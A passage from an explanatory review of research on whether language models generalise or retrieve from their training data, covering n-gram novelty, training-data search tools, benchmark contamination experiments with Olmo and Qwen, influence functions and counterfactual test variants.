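Some tokens, such as the end of a long name, are almost certain, so Merrill and colleagues assume that only a fraction r of tokens are uncertain, which changes qⁿ to q^(rn). With r = 0.9, at least 99 percent of 28-token runs should be new. They give 23 tokens instead of 28 because the last line of their derivation mistakenly replaces q^(rn) with (rq)ⁿ, but the error doesn't affect their argument. The larger DeepSeek-V4 model was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens, about a hundred times as many as the Pile contains, but a collection of that size raises the length by only about four tokens.

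We should therefore expect high n-novelty at these lengths from any fluent writer, whether or not the writer has understood anything. Nonsense can be even more novel. Merrill and colleagues point out that the phrase "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram" appears nowhere in Dolma, another very large open collection. In the question about the rolls, changing 4,817 to a random twelve-digit number makes almost every run that includes the whole number new, even though the template and the method stay the same.

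Long matches are much more informative. A match of 100 tokens can't plausibly be due to chance, so either the model has reproduced its training text or both texts follow some standard form.

Readers don't treat unusual wording as a reliable sign of originality either. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions in short passages of fiction by people and by models. An expression counted as creative if it was original and made sense in context. For the quarter of expressions with the highest n-gram novelty, about 91 percent of ratings did not meet that standard. This figure makes the link between novelty and creativity look weaker than it is, because the writers judged only about 7 percent of all expressions original, and the odds of a creative rating roughly doubled with each standard deviation of n-gram novelty. Still,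 a quarter of the creative expressions had below-average n-gram novelty. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which consists of ordinary phrases. More novel wording was also less likely to make sense in context in text from the two open models studied, but not in human text.

### Tools for searching open collections

Searching trillions of tokens quickly requires an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that begins there. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, like words with the same opening letters in a dictionary. The program finds the first and last occurrences in the list and calculates the count from the distance between them. Its indexes cover 5 trillion tokens and at least 2 quadrillion different n-grams. It counts a phrase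 in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens in less than 20 milliseconds.

They also used the index to find, at each point in a set of held-out human-written documents, the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurred in a version of the Pile from which they had removed overlapping documents. The median match was only six tokens long, which is consistent with the count above. Even so, a program that predicted the next token from what followed the longest match gave the correct token a probability above one half in 47 percent of cases. It was good at finishing long words, common phrases and names, but poor at recalling facts. Copying can therefore account for many individual tokens in ordinary text, even though very few whole sentences are copies.

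*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) turned the index into a public tool. When an Olmo model answers a question, the tool finds the stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. For the largest supported model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens, including post-training data, and takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer. It keeps only matches that are long or contain rare words, to avoid showing trivial ones.

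In one example, the model correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American high-school math contest. The tool found one step of the solution, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, word for word in the post-training data. We would expect such a match if models combine familiar steps into new solutions, but anyone solving the problem might also write this standard calculation. The developers warn that a match does not show that a document caused the answer. Testing for that requires other methods, which estimate how the answer would change if the document were removed from the training data.

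Small changes to a text can also make an exact search fail. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested whether OLMoTrace could find the source of a piece of code after someone had renamed its variables, which doesn't change how the program works. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. It did far worse on snippets of more than 15 tokens, because every new name interrupted the match and left only short fragments that many documents share.

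### Similar meaning

Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity*, measure novelty with embeddings instead. They define the novelty of an output y as its distance from the most similar passage d in the training collection C:

novelty(y) = min over d in C of [1 − cos(φ(y), φ(d))]

where φ turns a text into its embedding. They estimate this in three steps. First, the program cuts the collection into overlapping passages of 512 tokens and retrieves the 100 whose embeddings are closest to the output's. Second, it cuts the output into pieces of a chosen length, from 50 to 500 tokens, and compares each piece with the retrieved passages using a slower model that matches them token by token. It keeps the highest score for each piece. Third, it divides the scores by the median score of human-written text of a similar kind, cut into pieces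 of the same length. A result of 1 means that the output is as close to the training data as human text is, and a higher result means that it is closer.

The third step is necessary because the raw scores depend on the text's length and subject. Without it, a model might seem unoriginal only because there are few ways to write about the subject it was given.

They applied this to SmolLM and SmolLM2, two families of small models with public training data. When SmolLM continued a 1,000-token human-written passage, its text scored about 1, and SmolLM2's scored slightly higher. When the models wrote without a passage to continue, their text was closer to the training data, particularly in short pieces. Davydov and colleagues conclude that models draw on training text over much longer stretches than n-gram studies had suggested.

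They then looked at correct answers to three kinds of task. Solutions to GSM8K word problems were closer to the training data than rewritten passages or answers to general questions, presumably because there are few ways to write out a correct solution. The larger SmolLM2 models gave less novel answers than the smaller ones. Models with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and good responses, gave more novel answers than models without it.

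These last two comparisons are shaky because only correct answers counted, so each model was scored on a different set of questions. On GSM8K, 40 answers counted for the smaller untuned SmolLM2 model and 394 for the larger one. The instruction tuning result has a more serious problem because the index contains the pretraining data, so the method could count an answer as novel even if the tuned model had repeated it from its fine-tuning data.

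The paper's own example also casts doubt on the tuned models' extra novelty. Asked what happens if you swallow gum, the larger untuned SmolLM2 model answered that it isn't harmful, and scored 4.88. The tuned version answered that it can cause a blockage in the digestive system, and scored 0.51. Davydov and colleagues count both as correct, but the reference answer is that gum passes through the digestive system, so the tuned model's more novel answer looks worse.

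Even a perfect measure of similar meaning would not show whether a model had retrieved an answer. A solution that divides 4,817 by 36 and one that divides 7,290 by 48 can have nearly the same embedding. If a model worked out the second from scratch, its solution would still get a low novelty score because the explanation resembled many others.

### Duplicate questions in the training data

Developers who want to keep test questions out of their training data mostly search for shared wording. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed nine model releases, from GPT-3 to Claude Opus 4.5. Nearly all the methods the developers described compare strings of text, often by looking for a shared run of 10 to 20 tokens. Only the Gemini 2.5 report mentioned searching by meaning, and it gave no details.

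A thorough search by meaning is feasible for a small data set. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a check of 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items, including GSM8K and AIME problems, for exact matches, near-duplicates and similar meaning. That makes about 5 million pairs. Comparing the same test items with the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would mean about 10 trillion pairs.

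Spiesberger and colleagues narrowed the search with embeddings. They used a random 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining text, apart from the long documents, and all the post-training data of its Instruct version. They compared these with four benchmarks:

- MBPP, simple programming tasks in Python
- CodeForces, harder problems from programming competitions
- MuSR, of which they used the murder mysteries, long stories in which one of two suspects is guilty
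- ZebraLogic, puzzles about who lives in which house and owns which pet

For the two programming benchmarks, they took the training items most similar to each test item and had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge whether each was a semantic duplicate of the test item. They also checked whether the training item gave significant insight into solving a major part of the test problem.

The researchers found semantic duplicates for every MBPP item and for 76 percent of the CodeForces problems. Easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have them. Checking only the most similar training item for each problem would have found duplicates for just 28 percent of the CodeForces problems, so the figure depends heavily on how many training items are checked. The researchers add that the usual filters, which look for shared n-grams, miss these duplicates.

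For MuSR, the highest similarity was only about 0.4, and the researchers found no duplicates when they read the closest matches. But they found that the reinforcement learning data contained exact copies of about half the ZebraLogic puzzles. Olmo 3's developers had reported that the model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during that stage of training, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies are the likely reason.

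Cosine similarity alone did not reliably predict the judge's verdicts. Fewer than 1 percent of pairs with a similarity below 0.35 were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, but even above 0.8 it was only 60 to 85 percent. When the researchers compared the judge's verdicts on CodeForces with their own, the judge had missed about 30 percent of the cases in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem, but it rarely made the opposite mistake. These misses and the 1 percent sample both suggest that the true number of duplicates is higher than the number found.

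However, the definition of a duplicate is broad, and fewer CodeForces problems would probably have one if it covered only copies, rewordings and translations. In 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs, the two problems have different statements and share only an algorithm. Near-verbatim copies make up 15 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 2 percent of the MBPP pairs, and rewordings in the same language make up another 10 percent and 19 percent, respectively.

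One MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string. The matching training item is the problem of finding the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. Counting each 0 as 1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, so someone who knows the solution to the second has most of what they need to solve the first, though they still have to notice the connection.

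A duplicate question may also have a wrong answer. For an MBPP task about the volume of a sphere, the search found a function in a C-like language that multiplies by "(4/3)". In C, dividing the integer 4 by 3 gives 1, so the function returns the wrong volume. The judge was instructed to compare the tasks and ignore the solutions.

### Training on half a benchmark

Finding duplicates does not show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested this directly. They split three of the benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 Instruct on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. Some duplicates were exact copies. Language models produced the others by retelling a mystery with the same plot, rewording a puzzle, or writing a different program for the same task. The researchers also trained Olmo on items from its own training data that were similar to the test items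 but not duplicates. They then tested it on both halves and, as a control, on a related benchmark.

| Benchmark and training items | Duplicated half | Other half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before training | | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR, retold stories | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| MuSR, merely similar items | | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic, before training | | 36.9% | 50.1% |
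| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| ZebraLogic, merely similar items | | 22.9% | |
| MBPP, before training | | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP, new programs | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| MBPP, merely similar items | | 48.8% | 53.1% |

If the benchmark itself has only one figure, that figure is under "Other half". For MuSR, the control was True Detective, another set of mysteries. For ZebraLogic it was ARC Challenge, and for MBPP it was HumanEval, another set of short Python tasks.

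The MuSR results fit the description "shallow generalization" best. Training on either copies or retellings of half the mysteries raised scores by about 20 points on both halves, while the score on the control test, True Detective, barely changed. But the model scores close to chance on True Detective, and a test that is much too hard for a model may not show a real improvement. The flat control score is therefore weak evidence that the gain was narrow.

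ARC Challenge is a poor control for ZebraLogic. It consists of school science questions (it is unrelated to Chollet's ARC puzzles), so even a real improvement in logical deduction might not affect scores on it. There was also little improvement to transfer. Rewording the puzzles produced almost no gain, and shuffling the clues, changing the categories and rewording everything lowered the score to about 28 percent on both halves. Olmo 3 had already been trained on exact copies of about half the puzzles, so many of the "unseen" items were not new to it.

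MBPP is an exception to this pattern. Training on new programs for half the tasks raised the score on the other half by 7 points and the score on HumanEval by almost 12. The gain is hard to call shallow when it is larger on a different benchmark. An undated draft of the same study, *soft contamination*, suggests that the new programs were varied enough to require some generalization.

Training on merely similar items did not meaningfully improve scores on any of the three benchmarks, and it lowered the ZebraLogic score by 14 points. Closeness in embedding space is therefore not enough for one item to help with another. The MuSR result is weak evidence for this, since nothing in the training data was very similar to the mysteries. The other two results support using a judge, and they are a reason not to treat embedding distance as a measure of how much a model could have learned from its training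 data.

The quality of the worked solutions also mattered. In a separate run on exact copies of the mysteries, the model reached 87 percent with solutions by Opus 4.5 and 83 percent with solutions by the weaker GPT-4.1 mini. Part of the gain therefore came from the stronger model's reasoning, which having only the questions in the training data would not provide.

### Duplicates at a realistic rate

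Training only on duplicates is unrealistic, so the team also mixed them with ordinary data. For MBPP, about 40 percent of the items in the top 0.1 percent by similarity were duplicates, which suggests that about 4 in every 10,000 training items duplicate any given test item. To apply this rate to MuSR, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. They trained three models that had not yet been post-trained, going over the data ten times, and tested them on the other 125 mysteries.

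| Model | Before training | No duplicates | Retold duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Retold duplicates raised scores on unseen mysteries by 10 to 11 points over training on ordinary data alone. The difference was statistically significant for all three models, though only narrowly for Olmo. After five rounds of training, Olmo showed no difference, and part of the later gap arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57 to 51 percent. The draft gives gains of 13 to 19 points, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

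The rate is less realistic than it sounds. MBPP contains tasks that appear in many tutorials, such as picking out the even numbers in a list, but the team found no murder mysteries like MuSR's in the data it searched. Duplicates of the 125 mysteries also made up 5 percent of the training examples. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what would happen to a benchmark as widely imitated as MBPP than to what has happened to MuSR.

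Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing gives 50 percent, and all three models scored close to that before training. Training on the duplicates taught them to solve some of the mysteries, rather than raising the scores of models that could already solve them.

### Contamination or ordinary learning

It is hard to call that contamination in the usual sense. The unseen mysteries had no duplicates in the added data, and a held-out test is meant to reward learning from some examples of a task to do better on others. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this, which is why they call the gain generalization. They object to the common interpretation of a higher MuSR score as a sign that a model reasons better, because the model may only have become better at MuSR.

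This is a reasonable worry for MuSR's mysteries because a program generated them from templates. The plots involve means, motive and opportunity, along with facts that merely make someone look suspicious. A model trained on a hundred of them could learn what to look for and what to ignore, which would help with every other mystery from the same generator and perhaps with nothing else. If the model's score stayed unchanged on a control it could do well on, that would be good evidence of such narrow learning. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting such controls, but their own are not good enough to show it. Qwen3-8B even improved modestly on True Detective after training on the retold duplicates.

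The word "contamination" fits even less well for duplicates that share only an algorithm. A programmer would not be cheating if they learned from a textbook how to find the largest sum of a stretch of numbers and later saw that the same method solved a problem about 0s and 1s. But if the test was meant to show whether a model could invent the algorithm, solving the problem after seeing such a duplicate in training would be no evidence that it could. The same training item can therefore invalidate one inference from a score without invalidating another.

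An exercise that asks for a program to find the remainder of any division is a semantic duplicate of all 810 trillion versions of the question about the rolls. By this definition, none of those versions is new, so the novelty premise is false for all of them. A model that learned from that exercise would have got its method from the training data, but it would still have to work out the answers.

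## How answers depend on particular training documents

A model trained on the exercise about eggs and crates might still have learned to find remainders from other documents, and might have answered the question about the rolls just as well without that exercise. Researchers test for dependence mainly by comparing a model's accuracy with how often related material occurs in its training data, or by estimating how an answer would change if a particular document had counted for more or less during training.

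### Accuracy and frequency

A model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with one two-digit number as with another. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters trained on the Pile. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and counted how often the first number in each problem occurs in the Pile. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36 percent of the multiplications right, but its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of these first numbers than on the least frequent tenth. For addition, it got 88 percent right, and the gap was 17 points. Even the rarer numbers occur millions of times in the Pile.

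A model that had memorized multiplication facts would show this pattern. The gap grew to 90 points when the researchers counted how often a number appears close to the correct product. But they make no causal claim, and there may be a simpler explanation, since small numbers tend to be both more frequent and easier to multiply. When converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, GPT-J got more than 99 percent right with eight worked examples, and the gap disappeared.

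In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) controlled for difficulty by comparing common tasks with rare ones that are no harder. One task was to decode a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common because people use it to hide spoilers in online forums, and a shift of 3 is well known because Julius Caesar used it. The prompt stated the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82 percent of sentences with a shift of 1 and 76 percent with a shift of 3, but only 2 percent with a shift of 2. It scored below 3 percent on every shift except 1, 3 and 13.

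GPT-4 also did much worse on the rare versions of other tasks:

| Task | Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form a word from a list of words | Use first letters | 76% | Use second letters | 3% |
| Calculate with a given number | Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |

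The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training data, so McCoy and colleagues estimated frequencies from open collections. In one of these, alphabetical order came up about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. As a control, they had GPT-4 sort numbers in ascending and descending order, which come up about equally often, and it got 82 and 80 percent correct.

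The cipher results are good evidence that GPT-4 had not learned one general method for all shifts, or at least could not use it reliably when answering directly. They fit the idea that it stored separate procedures or patterns for the familiar shifts. However, the researchers did not ask it to work step by step. They also claim only that rare tasks are harder for language models, not that models cannot do them.

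The probability of the correct answer also mattered. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of ordinary sentences but only 13 percent of sentences made of shuffled words. This doesn't necessarily mean that it was retrieving. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

Suppose a model decodes a message imperfectly and is left with two candidates. The correct one fits the ciphertext nine times as well, but the other is a hundred times as common in ordinary writing. The model will give the common one a higher probability, even though it did most of the decoding correctly.

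### Rare tasks and reasoning models

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests with o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions of five tasks. For example, it formed words from first letters with 100 percent accuracy and from second letters with 99.9 percent accuracy. The near-total failures on rare tasks did not recur, which suggests that the model could apply a general method when it worked through the steps.

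Frequency still had some effect. The model wrote much more intermediate text when it had to use second letters, although it was just as accurate. When the researchers made sorting harder by choosing words that all began with "i", the model sorted them substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. Its accuracy at decoding ciphers ranged from 47 percent for the least probable sentences to 92 percent for the most probable.

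Later studies had similar findings. *CipherBank* (2025), which included reasoning models in its tests, found that models generally decoded text with familiar structure better than other text. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating instructions that spell out a strategy for a task. On shift ciphers, the method helped more with less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained what to do when a shift runs past the end of the alphabet. If so, models struggled with rare shifts partly because they had trouble finding the right procedure, rather than carrying it out.

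### Facts and worked solutions

Frequency may matter more for some kinds of question than for others. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied this in the Pythia models. They paired phrases from questions with phrases of related meaning from the correct answers. For a question phrase a and an answer phrase b, they calculated

P(b | a) = C(a, b) / C(a)

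where C(a, b) is how often the two phrases occur in the same document of the Pile, and C(a) is how often a occurs. They then checked whether the model gave higher probabilities to the answer phrases for which this fraction was higher. They call the correlation "distributional memorization". Unlike a search for long copied passages, the method can detect a link between two short phrases that are far apart in a document.

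On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the correlation exceeded 0.35 in the strongest version of the measure and increased with model size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, it was weaker and decreased with model size. The researchers found no significant correlation for translation or the GSM8K word problems. Larger models produced more pairs of source and translated phrases that never occur together in the Pile.

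This supports the retrieval view for trivia but not for translation. The GSM8K result is much less informative because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5 percent of the problems. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of memorization, so they treat a model as generalizing when its probabilities do not follow the counts. But if a model can't solve a problem, its probabilities may not follow the counts simply because they are poor.

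### How an influence function works

To find out whether a model's answers depend on a particular document, we could remove the document, train the model again and compare the answers. Doing this for each of millions of documents would take far too much computation. An influence function uses a single trained model to estimate how the answers would change.

Let L(x, θ) be the model's prediction error on a document x when its parameters are θ. Training looks for parameters that minimize the average error over N documents. Suppose we give one document x a small extra weight ε, so that training would instead minimize

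(1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(x, θ)

The best parameters θ* would then shift at the rate

dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

Here ∇L records how the error on x changes with each parameter. H, the Hessian, records how the average error curves as the parameters change, and multiplying by its inverse gives the distance the parameters would move before the errors on other documents stopped them. If f is the log-probability of the model's answer, the chain rule gives the document's influence on that answer:

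influence(x) = −∇f(θ*) · H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ*)

A positive score means that giving the document more weight would make the answer more probable. Without H⁻¹, the score is much like the product of gradients that measures similarity in Domingos's theorem.

For example, a very simple model might have one parameter, w, and always predict w. It trains on the numbers 2, 4 and 9, and its error on each is half the squared difference. The best w is the mean, 5. Since 9 is 4 above this prediction, giving the 9 an extra weight ε raises w by about 4ε. Removing the 9 corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the estimate is that w falls to about 3.67. It actually falls to 3, the mean of 2 and 4. The estimate is wrong because w doesn't change at a constant rate as ε changes. When there are millions of examples, removing one is a much smaller change, and this error almost vanishes.

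Influence estimates have other sources of error. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10^19 entries, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first to do this with a method called EK-FAC, in models with up to 52 billion parameters. The method treats the layers as independent, and researchers apply it only to the feed-forward parts, holding the attention parts fixed. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the error, which language model training rarely does. Because the formula considers documents one at a time, it can miss the combined effect of a group. If a thousand documents state the same fact, removing one may not change the model's answer, even though removing all of them would.

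### Influence on facts and on mathematics

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used EK-FAC to compare how answers to factual and mathematical questions depend on training documents. They gave two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, 40 factual questions each, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 mathematical ones. Both models had to calculate the slope of a line between two points. The smaller one also did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations. The researchers chose types of problem that the models solved at least 80 percent of the time.

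They scored the influence of 5 million 512-token passages from the pretraining data, about 2.5 billion tokens in all. They then searched the 500 most influential passages for the answer to each question. For math questions, they also counted the answer as found if its steps appeared in different passages, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Mathematical questions with the answer in the top 500 |
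|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For the mathematical questions, the influential passages tended to show similar calculations with different numbers or to explain a method. Passages that gave the method for finding a slope, in code or in mathematical notation, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1. A passage influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others. There was mostly no such correlation between factual questions, or between questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning.

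Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models answered the mathematical questions by applying procedures learned from many documents, rather than by retrieving the answers. The slope results are the best evidence for this, because the same passages mattered for different pairs of points. The missing arithmetic answers are weaker evidence, even though the researchers found steps of 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems elsewhere in the sample. A fact like 3 × 7 = 21 must occur in so many documents that a model could memorize it without depending much on any one of them. A model that already predicts the fact almost perfectly also has little left to learn from another copy, so ∇L is small for that part of the passage. The researchers partly corrected for this by dividing the scores by the size of each passage's gradient before ranking them, but that gradient reflects everything in the passage.

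They raise another possible explanation, that the models depend on rare documents that were not in the sample, but they think this is unlikely for simple arithmetic because the influential passages were so relevant. In the larger model, the most influential passages accounted for a slightly greater share of the total influence for mathematics than for facts. This was unexpected, since a method learned from many documents might spread the influence more widely. They suggest that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorize it, though the difference could also be noise.

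The study also left out fine-tuning data, which may matter more for mathematics in current models. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) applied influence functions to that stage. It found that mathematics examples helped with code and code examples helped with mathematics, particularly when the mathematics was difficult and the code was easy, which is hard to explain if models learn only answers.

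### Removing text and training again

The most direct way to check an influence estimate is to change the training data and train another model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, did this with small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or supported a particular fact, and confirmed which abilities the new model lacked. Then they checked whether influence functions, applied to the original model, ranked the removed sentences highly.

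For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86 percent of the ten most influential sentences contained the construction, but for facts the figure was at most 35 percent. In the model that learned from Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the most influential sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things it connects, such as Paris but not France, and only 19 percent mentioned both. If influence functions are this poor at finding supporting sentences in larger models too, Ruis and colleagues' figures of 55 and 30 percent may understate how much factual answers depend on documents that state the answers.

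Facts were also hard to remove, so even factual recall doesn't always depend on a sentence that states the fact. Taking out the supporting sentences lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy only from 20.5 to 17.3 percent on facts with enough support. *Rewriting History* (2025) similarly found that adding documents in which two names occur together helped a model learn the connection between them, but that other documents contributed too. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), a model still answered many questions in Persian after researchers removed the Persian sentences that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Removing mentions of the subject had a larger effect, and removing a similar amount of random text had almost none.

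Recalling a fact also seems to involve a procedure. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) describes training models on questions about capitals, all paired with wrong answers, and then on plain statements about the capitals of other countries. The models became much better at answering questions about those other countries, although they had never seen those facts as questions. The first stage taught them how to respond to the questions, even though it could not have taught them the right answers.

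*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) shows that training sentences can affect a model's grammatical accuracy without containing the construction being tested. The researchers used influence functions to find such sentences for 15 grammatical phenomena, removed them and trained new models from scratch. Accuracy on the phenomenon in question fell by a median of 11.4 points, while removing the sentences that mattered for a different phenomenon lowered it by only 0.3 points. The researchers also removed sentences that BM25, a standard search formula, ranked as similar in wording, and concluded that similar wording alone does not make a sentence important to the model. A search for similar wording can therefore miss text that a model depends on and return text that makes no difference.

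Matching words sometimes finds relevant training text better than influence functions do. In a test by Sindlinger and colleagues using reflexives such as "himself", the word-matching method BM25 found sentences with the right construction every time, while influence functions did so at most 30 percent of the time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons of the two approaches conflict, and that repeated or distracting material makes influence estimates less accurate.

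### Methods learned from many documents

Adding documents can show more directly whether a model learns a method. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replaced 0.09 percent of a billion-parameter model's training data with artificial math problems and solutions of at most 10 steps. The model did much better on such problems than a similar model trained without them, and it could solve some that needed more than 10 steps. In one example, it wrote out all 11 steps of the shortest solution. It could not have copied that solution from the added problems, but it would probably have failed without them.

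Varied examples may help too. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) found that pretraining on a large, varied set of reasoning examples gave scores about 9 points higher on average than pretraining on a smaller, narrower set of high-quality ones. The two sets differed in size as well as variety, but adding the smaller set to the larger one brought little further benefit on reasoning tasks.

To answer a question about slopes, a model depends on its training documents as a group, from which it learns a way of getting from the numbers in the question to an answer. Removing any one explanation of slopes would probably change little, but the model might well fail if we removed every document that explains or uses them. No document needs to contain the slope for the particular points in the question. These results don't fit the claim that models only retrieve answers, or the claim that a model which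 was never shown the answer must have reasoned independently of its training data. Using a learned method counts as retrieval only if, like Chollet, we include the retrieval of procedures.

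## Tests that alter familiar tasks or withhold them from training

Searches of the training data and influence estimates are limited to the data a model has already learned from. Experimenters can also control how new a task is. They can change a familiar task so that remembered answers are no longer correct, which works with any model, or they can train a model on data that excludes certain material.

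### Changing the rules

In base 9, which has no digit 9, the sum of 25 and 36 is 62. Someone who understands carrying can work this out, but someone who has only memorized ordinary sums will say 61. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, built 11 tests on this idea, which they call counterfactual tasks. Each requires the same kind of reasoning as a familiar task but changes one of its assumptions, and the prompt states the change. To check whether a model had understood the change, they also asked it a much easier question, such as which number follows a given one in base 9.

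The table shows some of GPT-4's results when the prompt told it to think step by step.

| Task | Change | Usual version | Changed version | Easy check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 9 | 98% | 39% | 90% |
| Predict a Python program's output | Lists are numbered from 1 instead of 0 | 74% | 25% | 91% |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | The premises contradict common sense | 99% | 83% | 97% |
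| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops swap places | 88% | 54% | 100% |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | One matching rule is reversed | 100% | 61% | 96% |

GPT-4 nearly always understood the new rule but did worse when it had to apply that rule. Its chess score was close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. It did better with changes that people write about more often. In bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, it got 60 and 74 percent of the sums right, compared with 57 percent in base 11. Its results on shift ciphers followed the same pattern.

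But GPT-4 could not have reached 39 percent accuracy in base 9 just by reciting memorized base-10 answers. With 16 worked examples in the prompt, its accuracy rose to 88 percent. It also tended to do better on altered tasks when it did well on their usual versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that a model can both reason and recite, and that success on a standard test is not enough to show a general ability.

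### New problems of a familiar kind

A milder change keeps the rules but uses new questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write 1,205 word problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from any language model. They kept this new set, GSM1k, private. A model that had memorized GSM8K's published test questions should do worse on the new ones.

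Some models scored lower on the new problems than on GSM8K, by up to 8 percentage points. These included most versions of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops, which suggests that they had partly memorized the questions. Even so, Phi-2, which dropped by 6 points, solved more than half of the new problems, so memorization had inflated its score but could not account for most of its correct answers.

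Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. In another set, they added a statement that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44, 58 and 88 kiwis, and five of them are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

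| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41% | 11% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 81% | 18% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 77% |

Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that these models match patterns from their training data and do not reason formally.

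The drop for new names and numbers is weaker evidence than it seems. Each model answered only 100 original questions, and the 50 versions of a question tend to be easy or hard together, so the 5,000 new questions carry less information than 5,000 independent ones would. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for this and found a statistically significant change in only 8. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a different test, and they acknowledge that their results would not be significant under assumptions that some critics prefer.

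Długosz and colleagues also found that the new questions contain larger numbers. They measured this by adding up the logarithms of the whole numbers in each question:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

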